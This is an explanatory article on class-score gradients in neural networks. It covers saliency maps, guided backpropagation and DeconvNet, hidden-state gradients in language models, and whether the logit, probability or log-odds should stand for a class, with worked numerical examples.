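# Class-score gradients: saliency maps and the directions that support a class

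## Scores, gradients and hidden states

A class-score gradient is the derivative of the score a neural network gives a class, taken with respect to the network's input or one of its hidden states. Researchers use it to find which parts of an input affect an output, and which small changes to a hidden state would raise a class's score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to shade the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. The same derivative can be computed inside a language model, where the classes are words and pieces of words.

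### From an input to a probability

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one number, called a class score or logit, for each class on a fixed list. A score can be positive or negative and has no natural unit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024), ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.3 million training images that people labelled with 1000 classes, including "bird", "bus" and "sofa". A network that classifies these images therefore returns 1000 scores.

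The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k)

Suppose a network with three classes gives "bird" a score of 2, "bus" 1 and "sofa" −1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 10.48, gives probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores doesn't change them, and a class that scores one point higher than another is always e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

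### The gradient and the directional derivative

A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the brightness values of its pixels. The partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which a class score S changes when xᵢ changes and the other values stay fixed. The gradient ∇S is the vector of all these partial derivatives at a particular input. It has one component for each input value, so the gradient for an image can itself be displayed as an image.

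A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two internal units P and Q, and one class score:

P = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
Q = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)
S = 2P + Q

At the input (2, 3), P is 5, Q is 4 and the score is 14. Both units are above zero there, so the formula simplifies to S = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, and the gradient is (3, 4). A small increase in x₁ raises the score by three times its size, and a small increase in x₂ raises it by four times its size.

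The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the input moves in a chosen direction, which may change several inputs at once. It equals the inner product of the gradient with a vector v of length 1 that points in that direction. In the example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so a step that way leaves the score unchanged. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so a step of length 0.1 that way, to the input (2.06, 3.08), raises the score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, to 14.5.

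No direction does better than 5. The inner product of the gradient with a unit vector equals the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle θ between them:

∇S · v = ‖∇S‖ cos θ

A cosine is at most 1, and reaches 1 when the angle is zero, so the score increases fastest when v points along the gradient. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines the gradient as the vector that gathers the partial derivatives and gives the direction of steepest ascent. This direction depends on measuring the size of a step by Euclidean distance, and a different measure can make another direction the steepest.

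The same formula implies that, when the gradient is not zero, every direction less than 90 degrees from it has a positive directional derivative, so a small enough step in that direction raises the class score. These supporting directions make up half of all directions, and the gradient is the one that raises the score fastest. Finding that a direction supports a class is therefore weak evidence that the direction has anything special to do with that class.

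### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural network training, finds the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network would take 150,000 extra runs for an image with 150,000 values.

In the small network, the forward pass computes P, Q and S and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the score S, which changes at rate 2 with P and at rate 1 with Q. Both units are above zero, so they pass changes through unaltered. P and Q each change at rate 1 with x₁, so the derivative of S with respect to x₁ is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. For x₂ the rates are 1 and 2, so the derivative is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

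x₁ and x₂ affect the score only through P and Q, so the backward pass computes the score's derivatives with respect to P and Q once and uses them for both inputs. This reuse happens at every layer of a deep network, so one backward pass is enough for any number of inputs. Working from inputs to output requires a separate pass for each input.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that a backward-mode gradient takes less than 6 times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 times as the usual figure. In the survey's timings for a thermodynamics formula with 50 input variables, computing the gradient in backward mode took about 2 times as long as evaluating the formula. Forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and nudging the inputs took 28.6 times as long.

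The computer has to keep the values from the forward pass in memory. Each backward pass computes the gradient of only one score, so the gradients of all 1000 ImageNet scores would take 1000 passes.

Training uses this method to differentiate an error with respect to the network's weights, and then adjusts the weights. A class-score gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to the input or an internal state, and computing it leaves the weights unchanged.

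### ReLU units and linear regions

P and Q are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bend at zero lets a network do more than compute a weighted sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that with no nonlinearity between the layers, the network would collapse into a single affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Each class score's gradient would then be the same at every input.

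Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Later layers add boundaries that fold where they cross earlier ones. Together, these boundaries cut the input space into tiles, or linear regions. Inside a tile no unit switches on or off, so each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, and the whole network is a composition of affine maps, which is itself affine. Balestriero and colleagues write the network's output on a tile as a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that all the class scores share the same tiles. Each row of the matrix is therefore the gradient of one class score and is constant across the tile.

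The gradient predicts the effect of a step exactly if the step stays within a tile, but it can be wrong if the step crosses a boundary. In the small network, Q is off where x₁ + 2x₂ is below 4. For a step from (2, 3) to (1, 1), the gradient (3, 4) predicts a score of 14 − 3 − 8 = 3. The true score is 4, because Q is off at (1, 1) and the gradient there is (2, 2). Exactly on a boundary, the score may have a kink and no single gradient, so software chooses a value by convention. Simonyan and colleagues let a derivative through a ReLU only when the unit's input is above zero.

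The distance an input can move before crossing a boundary depends on the network and may be very short. Balestriero and colleagues show a flat slice through the input space of a five-layer network that classifies 64-by-64-pixel photographs as Egyptian cats or tabbies. Even that small slice contains a very large number of tiles.

### A language model as a classifier

A language model predicts how a text continues. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Given "Paris is the capital of", it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a well-trained model gives "France" a high score. Language models have many more classes than ImageNet. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256, according to *VASAE* (2026).

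Nearly all the models that matter here are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at every position in the text, one position per token. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. (A token cannot change by a small amount, so an input gradient for a language model is a gradient with respect to embeddings.) The vector then goes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

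h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and block_ℓ is everything that layer computes. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The stream is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 4096 wide in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

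Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Attention carries information between positions, and in models that predict the next token it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. So the hidden state at "of", the last position, can hold information about "Paris", and the model makes its prediction from that position.

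Two steps lead from the last hidden state to the scores. A final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size; in many current models it divides by the root mean square of the components and then multiplies each component by a learned constant. After that the model takes the inner product of the result with a fixed vector for each token, the token's unembedding vector. These vectors form the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U:

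scores = W_U · norm(h_L)

If a hidden state is (1, 7) and the learned constants are both 1, its root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 and the normalised state is (0.2, 1.4). An unembedding vector of (1, 2) for "France" then gives a score of 0.2 + 2.8 = 3, and one of (3, 1) for "Spain" gives 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. Softmax makes "France" about 2.7 times as probable as "Spain". Doubling the hidden state to (2, 14) would leave the scores unchanged, because the root mean square would double too.

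A backward pass works the same way from the score of "France" as from the score of "bird". It computes the derivative with respect to the hidden state at each layer and position it passes through, so hidden-state gradients take almost no extra computation. The score is a curved function of the hidden state, rather than a piecewise linear one, because attention contains a softmax, normalisation involves a division, and many recent models replace ReLU with smooth gated units. The gradient gives a linear approximation whose error, for small steps, shrinks with the square of the step size.

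### Reading and changing hidden states

Gradients are one of several tools for studying hidden states, and much of the evidence about them comes from comparison with the others.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a model's hidden states while keeping the model fixed. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the label, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the model uses that information.

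Steering means adding a vector v to the hidden state h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state on prompts with the desired property minus the average on prompts without it. In one demonstration, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) steered two small models toward "Paris" on prompts whose answer was London. Steering worked at a layer chosen using the paper's diagnostic but had no effect at the middle layer.

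In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's computation and checks how the output changes. The researcher can set a component to zero or to its average value, or remove a single direction from the hidden state h by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, where v is a unit vector along that direction.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. In the best-known case, which Zhang and colleagues recount, Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then copied hidden states back in from a clean run, one at a time, to see which ones restored the answer. The result depends on the prompts and the measure of success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat patching as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, not as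 a full account of the model's algorithm.

Steering, ablation and patching change the computation and measure the effect. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change without making it. Researchers use input gradients to find which parts of a particular photograph or sentence the score depends on, and gradients at a hidden layer to find which direction in the hidden state supports the class.

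## The class-score gradient and the saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in December 2013, but both ideas behind the paper date from 2009. Researchers in Montreal had followed a gradient through the space of images to find what a unit in a network responds to. A group in Berlin had used the gradient at a single input to explain the prediction for that input.

### Two precursors

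The weights of a first-layer unit can be displayed as an image, which shows what the unit responds to. Units in deeper layers have no weights on the pixels, so Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the image that activates such a unit most. They started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the image a step along the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of images in the dataset, because otherwise the search could raise the activation just by scaling the image up. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

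They tried this on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many separate peaks. On 20-by-20 patches, the starts no longer led to consistent patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that the search needs a careful starting point and does not show which changes to the image leave the unit's activation largely unchanged.

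In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a two-class classifier's prediction as the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input being classified. They kept the sign of each entry, which shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability.

Baehrens and colleagues ran their main test on 6512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a probabilistic classifier on 2000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and that five others counteract this effect. Nine of the ten had positive gradients, and the exception hardly occurred in the training data. All five protective substructures had negative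 gradients. When all 142 features were ranked by average gradient, the known causes had a mean rank of 19 and the protective substructures a mean rank of 138.

The best argument for explaining predictions one at a time came from steroids, because a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden how they differ from other compounds. The epoxide group, one of the ten harmful substructures, had a gradient just below zero in almost all steroids but a positive gradient in almost all other compounds. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this group's harmful effect.

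### From a linear model to a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given photograph I₀ by their influence on the score of a class c. They began with a case where the ranking is obvious, a linear model:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here, I is the image as a list of pixel values, w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. If a pixel's value goes up by 1, the score changes by that pixel's weight, so the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance.

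A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to I₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with a linear model:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the class-score gradient and serves as the weights. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact within the linear region around I₀.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted w without relying on the linear model. In this interpretation, the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most. If the gradient stays constant, a pixel with a derivative of 4 has to change by only 0.25 to move the score by 1, while a pixel with a derivative of 0.5 has to change by 2. They expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object.

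Three more steps turn w into a picture. The first is to take the absolute value of every derivative, so that only the strength of the effect remains. The second deals with colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, hence three derivatives, and the map keeps the largest of the three absolute values:

M_ij = max over colour channels k of |w_ijk|

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 gets a saliency of 0.7, the largest absolute value. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) remark in *A matter of attitude* that taking the maximum may seem arbitrary, but that almost every later paper does the same. The choice can change how pixels rank. A pixel with derivatives (0.7, 0, 0) ranks above one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by the maximum, but below it by the length of the vector, which is 0.7 for the first pixel and 0.87 for the second.

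The network classified each photograph using ten cropped and mirrored versions of it, so Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map for each version and, as the last step, averaged the ten maps. They took absolute values before averaging, so a positive derivative in one crop does not cancel a negative one in another.

Saliency maps require no training data beyond images and their class labels. The published maps are for the highest-scoring class on randomly selected test photographs, but the same computation works for any of the 1000 classes. Courses still teach the method. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a section on saliency maps and, soon after, one on whether such maps reflect what the model uses.

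### A worked example

A network with three inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show two important properties of these maps:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)
S = 2h₁ − h₂

The unit h₁ counts in favour of the class and h₂ counts against it.

At the input (1, 1, 0), h₁ is 1. The sum inside h₂ is −1, so h₂ is 0 and the score S is 2. Near this input S = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and the gradient is (2, 2, 0).

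Raising x₃ to 2 while keeping x₁ and x₂ at 1 gives the input (1, 1, 2). Both units are then 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Near this input, S = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 2, so the gradient is (3, 2, −1).

The map describes only how the score responds to small changes around a particular input. x₁ has the value 1 at both inputs, but its derivative rises from 2 to 3 because at the second input an increase in x₁ both strengthens h₁ and weakens h₂. At the first input, x₃ has a derivative of zero and would appear black in a saliency map. This is correct for small steps because the score does not change until x₃ reaches 1, but raising x₃ to 2 halves the score.

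Taking the absolute value removes the sign of each derivative, so the saliency map doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. The map at (1, 1, 2) is (3, 2, 1), which makes x₃ a third as bright as x₁. The derivative with respect to x₃ is −1, but a derivative of +1 would look the same. Increasing x₃ lowers the score, and reducing it from 2 to 1 raises the score to 2.

In a real network the gradient can change over much shorter distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took a photograph that an ImageNet classifier recognised and added random noise too faint for a person to see. They moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel. The classifier was right at every step, yet the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Smilkov and colleagues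 suspect that these fluctuations make raw saliency maps look speckled. To reduce the speckle, they averaged the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. The averaged maps looked cleaner and changed little beyond about 50 copies. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye, and they allow that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

### Signed and absolute maps

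Taking the absolute value discards the derivative's sign, and Smilkov and colleagues found that whether this helps depends on the images. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values, and they suggest this is because an object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings. A white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives, because brightening the ball raises the "ball" score, while a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones.

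The dark ball also shows that a pixel can have a negative derivative and still support the class. The derivative is negative because making the ball darker would raise the score, and the ball's darkness helps make it recognisable. In the worked example, x₃ does count against the class, but this conclusion depends on treating zero as the absence of x₃. For a pixel, zero doesn't mean absence, because black is a colour like any other.

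*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left saliency maps out of its comparison of methods because they use absolute values and so can't separate positive from negative evidence.

*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) instead treats the size of a derivative as important regardless of its sign. It also groups earlier methods by how they handle negative derivatives: some discard them as irrelevant to the class, some interpret them differently depending on the data, and some count them as an indication of the class.

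Llorente and colleagues kept the signs by splitting each map in two. Their positive map contains only the derivatives above zero, and their negative map contains the sizes of those below zero. The pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.4 in the positive map and 0.7 in the negative one. To compare these with ordinary saliency maps, they blackened the pixels of test images in order of saliency and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction. They then measured the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller when the prediction changes sooner. For a pre-trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the area was 0.28 with the ordinary map and 0.21 with the positive map. For the newer ConvNeXt, it was 0.49 and 0.37. The positive map did better than the ordinary map on all six combinations of network and dataset, and the negative map did better on all six when they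 turned pixels white instead.

This test favours signed maps by design. Blackening a pixel lowers its value, which should lower the score if the derivative is positive. The ordinary map also includes pixels with negative derivatives, and darkening those should raise the score. The result is therefore good evidence that the sign of a derivative still helps predict the effect of large changes, but weaker evidence that the pixels in the positive map matter more to the network.

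The sign of a derivative, like its size, depends on the input at which it is evaluated. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) gives an example with nine inputs in a 3-by-3 grid, where the score includes the terms x₅ − x₅x₂. These terms contribute 1 − x₂ to the derivative with respect to the centre cell x₅, which is positive when x₂ is 0.5 and negative when x₂ is 2.

### An image of the class

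The other technique in the 2013 paper uses the same derivative but doesn't start from a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues adapted the search of Erhan and colleagues to find an image that gets a high score for a class:

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty that grows with the squared length of the image, and λ sets its strength. They started from an image of zeros, repeatedly moved it along the gradient of this expression, and then added the average training image, which they had subtracted from the data before training. They maximised the score instead of the softmax probability because lowering the scores of other classes also raises the probability.

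Unlike the class image, which represents the whole class, a saliency map describes one photograph. For a linear model, though, the two would hold nearly the same information. The saliency map would be |w_c| for every photograph. The class image would be w_c/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights, because setting the gradient of the penalised score to zero gives w_c − 2λI = 0.

In the worked example with λ = 0.5, the search for a class image ends at (2, 2, 0) from either (1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 2) if the steps are small. The gradient there is (2, 2, 0), which the penalty exactly balances. The x₃ entry is zero in this class image but nonzero in the saliency map at (1, 1, 2).

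For a large network, the search finds only a local maximum. The published class images each combine several aspects of an object's appearance, and later researchers worked on making such pictures easier to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new penalties for this purpose. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* restricted the search to images that a second network had learned to generate, and the results look almost real. Much of that realism must come from the second network, so it is hard to tell from the picture alone what the classifier has learned.

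### The localisation test

If the salient pixels lie on the object, a saliency map should help to find it. Simonyan and colleagues tested this in the 2013 edition of ILSVRC, the annual ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the localisation task, in which a program has to name the objects in an image and draw a box around one instance of each. It gets five guesses per image. A guess is correct if the label is right and the overlap between the drawn box and the true box is more than half the area they cover together.

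A saliency map often picks out just the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's face, so a box around the brightest pixels would be too small. Simonyan and colleagues used the map only as a starting point for GraphCut, a method that divides an image into foreground and background by colour:

1. The 5% of pixels with the highest saliency (above the 95% quantile) supplied a model of the object's colours.
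2. The 30% with the lowest saliency supplied a model of the background's colours.
3. GraphCut assigned every pixel to one or the other, including the 65% in between.
4. The largest connected patch of foreground became the object, and its bounding box became the guess.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes, and the error was 46.4%. The winner, OverFeat, was a network trained on boxes as well as labels, and its error was 29.9%. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only these two entries for this task.

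Wrong labels account for some of the 46.4% error, because a guess with the wrong label counts as wrong wherever its box is. The network of Simonyan and colleagues left the right label out of its five guesses for 17.7% of images. If the same network supplied the labels in the localisation test, it had the right label for 82.3% of images and also a good enough box for 53.6%, or about two thirds of the correctly labelled images. This is a good result for a network trained without boxes.

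Simonyan and colleagues also point out that they beat their own 2012 entry, which was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. That comparison is weaker evidence about saliency, since the older entry used a different kind of classifier. In 2014 the group switched to a network trained to predict boxes directly and won with an error of 25.3%, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014).

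The test supports the claim that very salient pixels tend to fall on the object and the least salient ones on the background. It can't check finer differences in saliency, because GraphCut discards them. A map can also mark the object without showing what the network uses to recognise it.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

A few weeks before the saliency paper, Zeiler and Fergus published a different way to trace a unit back to the pixels, the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet). A convolutional network slides small patterns of weights, called filters, across the image, applies a ReLU to the results, and often follows this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The DeconvNet runs these steps in reverse. To examine one activation, Zeiler and Fergus set all others in its layer to zero and worked back to the pixels layer by layer. They put each value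 back where max-pooling had found it, set negative values to zero, and applied flipped versions of the filters.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that applying a DeconvNet is almost the same as computing a gradient by backpropagation. Both apply the flipped filter at a convolution, and both send the value at a max-pooling layer back to the place where the maximum was. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation lets a derivative through if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, while DeconvNet lets a value through if the value itself is positive. Zeiler and Fergus chose this rule because activations after a ReLU are never negative, and they wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative too.

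*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which lets a value through only if the unit was on and the value is positive. This removes the influence of units that would lower the activation being studied. Guided backpropagation produced sharper pictures than DeconvNet and also worked in networks without max-pooling, where DeconvNet failed for the higher layers.

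To illustrate the rules with the worked example, let a second class have the score T = h₂ − h₁. The backward pass for S starts with gradients of 2 at h₁ and −1 at h₂, and the one for T starts with −1 at h₁ and 1 at h₂.

| Score and input | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S at (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| S at (1, 1, 2) | (3, 2, −1) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
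| T at (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| T at (1, 1, 2) | (−2, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

DeconvNet gives the same result at both inputs because, without max-pooling, its rule uses nothing from the forward pass. Guided backpropagation does depend on the input, but at (1, 1, 2) it assigns x₃ no influence on S, although raising x₃ by 0.1 lowers S by 0.1. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither method computes a true gradient.

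DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps are much cleaner than ordinary saliency maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested whether they depend on the class. They gave a trained VGG-16 network a picture of a tabby cat and computed maps for the highest-scoring class and for other, randomly chosen classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

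Their explanation starts from a network with one layer of random filters. A filter's unit is on at an image patch only if the filter has a positive inner product with the patch. The filters that are on therefore all point somewhat towards the patch but are otherwise random. Adding many of them with positive weights cancels the random parts and leaves the common part, which is the patch itself. Guided backpropagation does this because it discards every negative weight. The class affects only which filters enter the sum, and with enough filters that makes hardly any difference. The true gradient keeps the negative weights, so the common part cancels too, and in a random network the map is noise. Nie and colleagues show that max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation.

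A trained network is not random, and its gradient map can pick out pixels that matter to the class. But by the same argument, a sharp outline of a cat can appear in a map for a class unrelated to cats. Smilkov and colleagues saw this weakness in photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog. They subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and of the methods they compared, guided backpropagation seemed to separate the two objects least. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, likewise says that both methods have high resolution but do not discriminate between classes.

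## Which number stands for the class

A saliency map for a class requires one number to represent that class, and there are several candidates. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit. Other researchers use the probability, the log-probability or the difference between two logits. The choice can change the map for the same photograph.

### Raising a class or lowering its rivals

A class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for their class images. Take three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), whose probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit by 1 lifts the first probability to 0.84. Lowering the other two logits by 1 has the same effect, because the differences between the logits are the same. A search for an image that maximizes the probability can therefore raise it without adding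 anything that looks like the class. When Simonyan and colleagues tried this, the pictures did not show the class clearly.

This is a good reason if the aim is a picture of one class. But people often use a saliency map to learn why the network chose one class over another, and then evidence against the other classes is part of the answer.

### The gradient of a log-probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

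log p_c = S_c − log Σₖ exp(S_k)

By the chain rule, the gradient of the last term is Σₖ exp(S_k) ∇S_k divided by Σₖ exp(S_k). Each exponential divided by the total is a probability, so

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇S_k

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. For the first class at logits S = (2, 1, 0), this is 0.33 ∇S₁ − 0.24 ∇S₂ − 0.09 ∇S₃, where the coefficients sum to zero.

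An input that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Suppose the network has two inputs and the gradients of the three logits are (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). The gradient of the first logit makes x₁ look three times as important as x₂. But x₁ raises all three logits at the same rate, so it doesn't change any probability, and the gradient of log p₁ is (0, 0.42).

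The gradient of the probability p_c is p_c ∇ log p_c, which is (0, 0.28) in the example. Another option is the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), which equals the logit S_c minus the log of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. Its gradient is ∇S_c minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 here.

| Number differentiated | Gradient at logits (2, 1, 0) | Gradient at logits (10, 1, 0) |
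|---|---|---|
| Logit S₁ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probability p₁ | (0, 0.28) | (0, 0.0002) |
| Log-probability log p₁ | (0, 0.42) | (0, 0.0002) |
| Log-odds of class 1 | (0, 1.27) | (0, 1.27) |
| Difference S₁ − S₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

At a given input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds are positive multiples of one another, so their saliency maps differ only in overall brightness. The logit's map can look quite different.

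The equivalence no longer holds when a method combines gradients from several inputs. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The probability changes along this path, so the multiples change too. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used this method to rank the prompt tokens behind a language model's answers to 120 questions. The rankings from the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and those from the log-probability and the probability had a correlation of 0.47. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since Nguyen found that the method's totals were unstable on this model.

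### Confident predictions

The log-probability gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, as the right-hand column of the table shows. It equals the log-odds gradient times 1 − p_c, which is about 0.00017 at logits (10, 1, 0). The probability gradient has an additional factor of p_c, so it also approaches zero when the class is very unlikely.

The small gradients of a confident prediction are harmless in principle when researchers study one photograph, because they can brighten the map. They become a problem when researchers compare or average gradients across inputs, because confident predictions then have almost no influence on the result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add that noise from training can easily outweigh such small gradients.

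Two recent methods return to the logit for this reason. *GAUGE* (2026), which classifies from incomplete evidence of several kinds, differentiates the logit of the predicted class. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits in language models. The log-odds also avoids the problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes the log-odds for tracing predictions back to training examples, and proves that its gradient with respect to the logits stays away from zero however confident the model is.

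The same compression affects methods that delete inputs instead of differentiating. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction supported by two redundant cues. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses log-odds when it fits a linear model to a language model's output. Log-odds can take any value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

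### The shared-shift objection

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the gradient of a single logit need not say anything about how a network tells classes apart. Their argument has four premises:

1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.
2. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves those differences alone. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original at every input, and has the same training loss.
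3. The gradient of each logit changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the new gradient can be anything.
4. Two networks with the same probabilities everywhere discriminate between the classes in the same way, so an explanation of how they discriminate should be the same for both.

In the example, adding g = −3x₁ to all three logits changes the first gradient from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and adding 50x₁ changes it to (53, 1). If someone chose a g whose gradient is a large copy of a picture, that picture would dominate every saliency map the network produces, without changing the network's predictions.

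The first three premises are mathematical. The fourth is open to dispute, because someone who studies how a network computes its "cat" score could say that the altered network does compute a different score. Lerma and Lucas reply that training compares only the probabilities with the labels, so the training target gives no meaning to any amount common to all the logits. That reply is convincing if the question is why the network chose "cat", but less so if the question is about the network's internal computation.

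The objection does not apply to the difference between two logits, because (S_a + g) − (S_b + g) = S_a − S_b. Nor does it apply to any weighted sum of logits whose weights add up to zero. The gradients of the log-probability and the log-odds are also covered, because they are weighted sums of the logits' gradients with weights that add up to zero.

A gradient that escapes this objection can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. The networks with and without the oscillation are only nearly equivalent, but no accuracy test would distinguish them.

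### Ordinarily trained networks

The objection shows what could happen, but ordinary training does not deliberately add an arbitrary g. Logit gradients helped Simonyan and colleagues find objects. Srinivas and Fleuret accept that logit-gradient maps are often informative and try to explain why.

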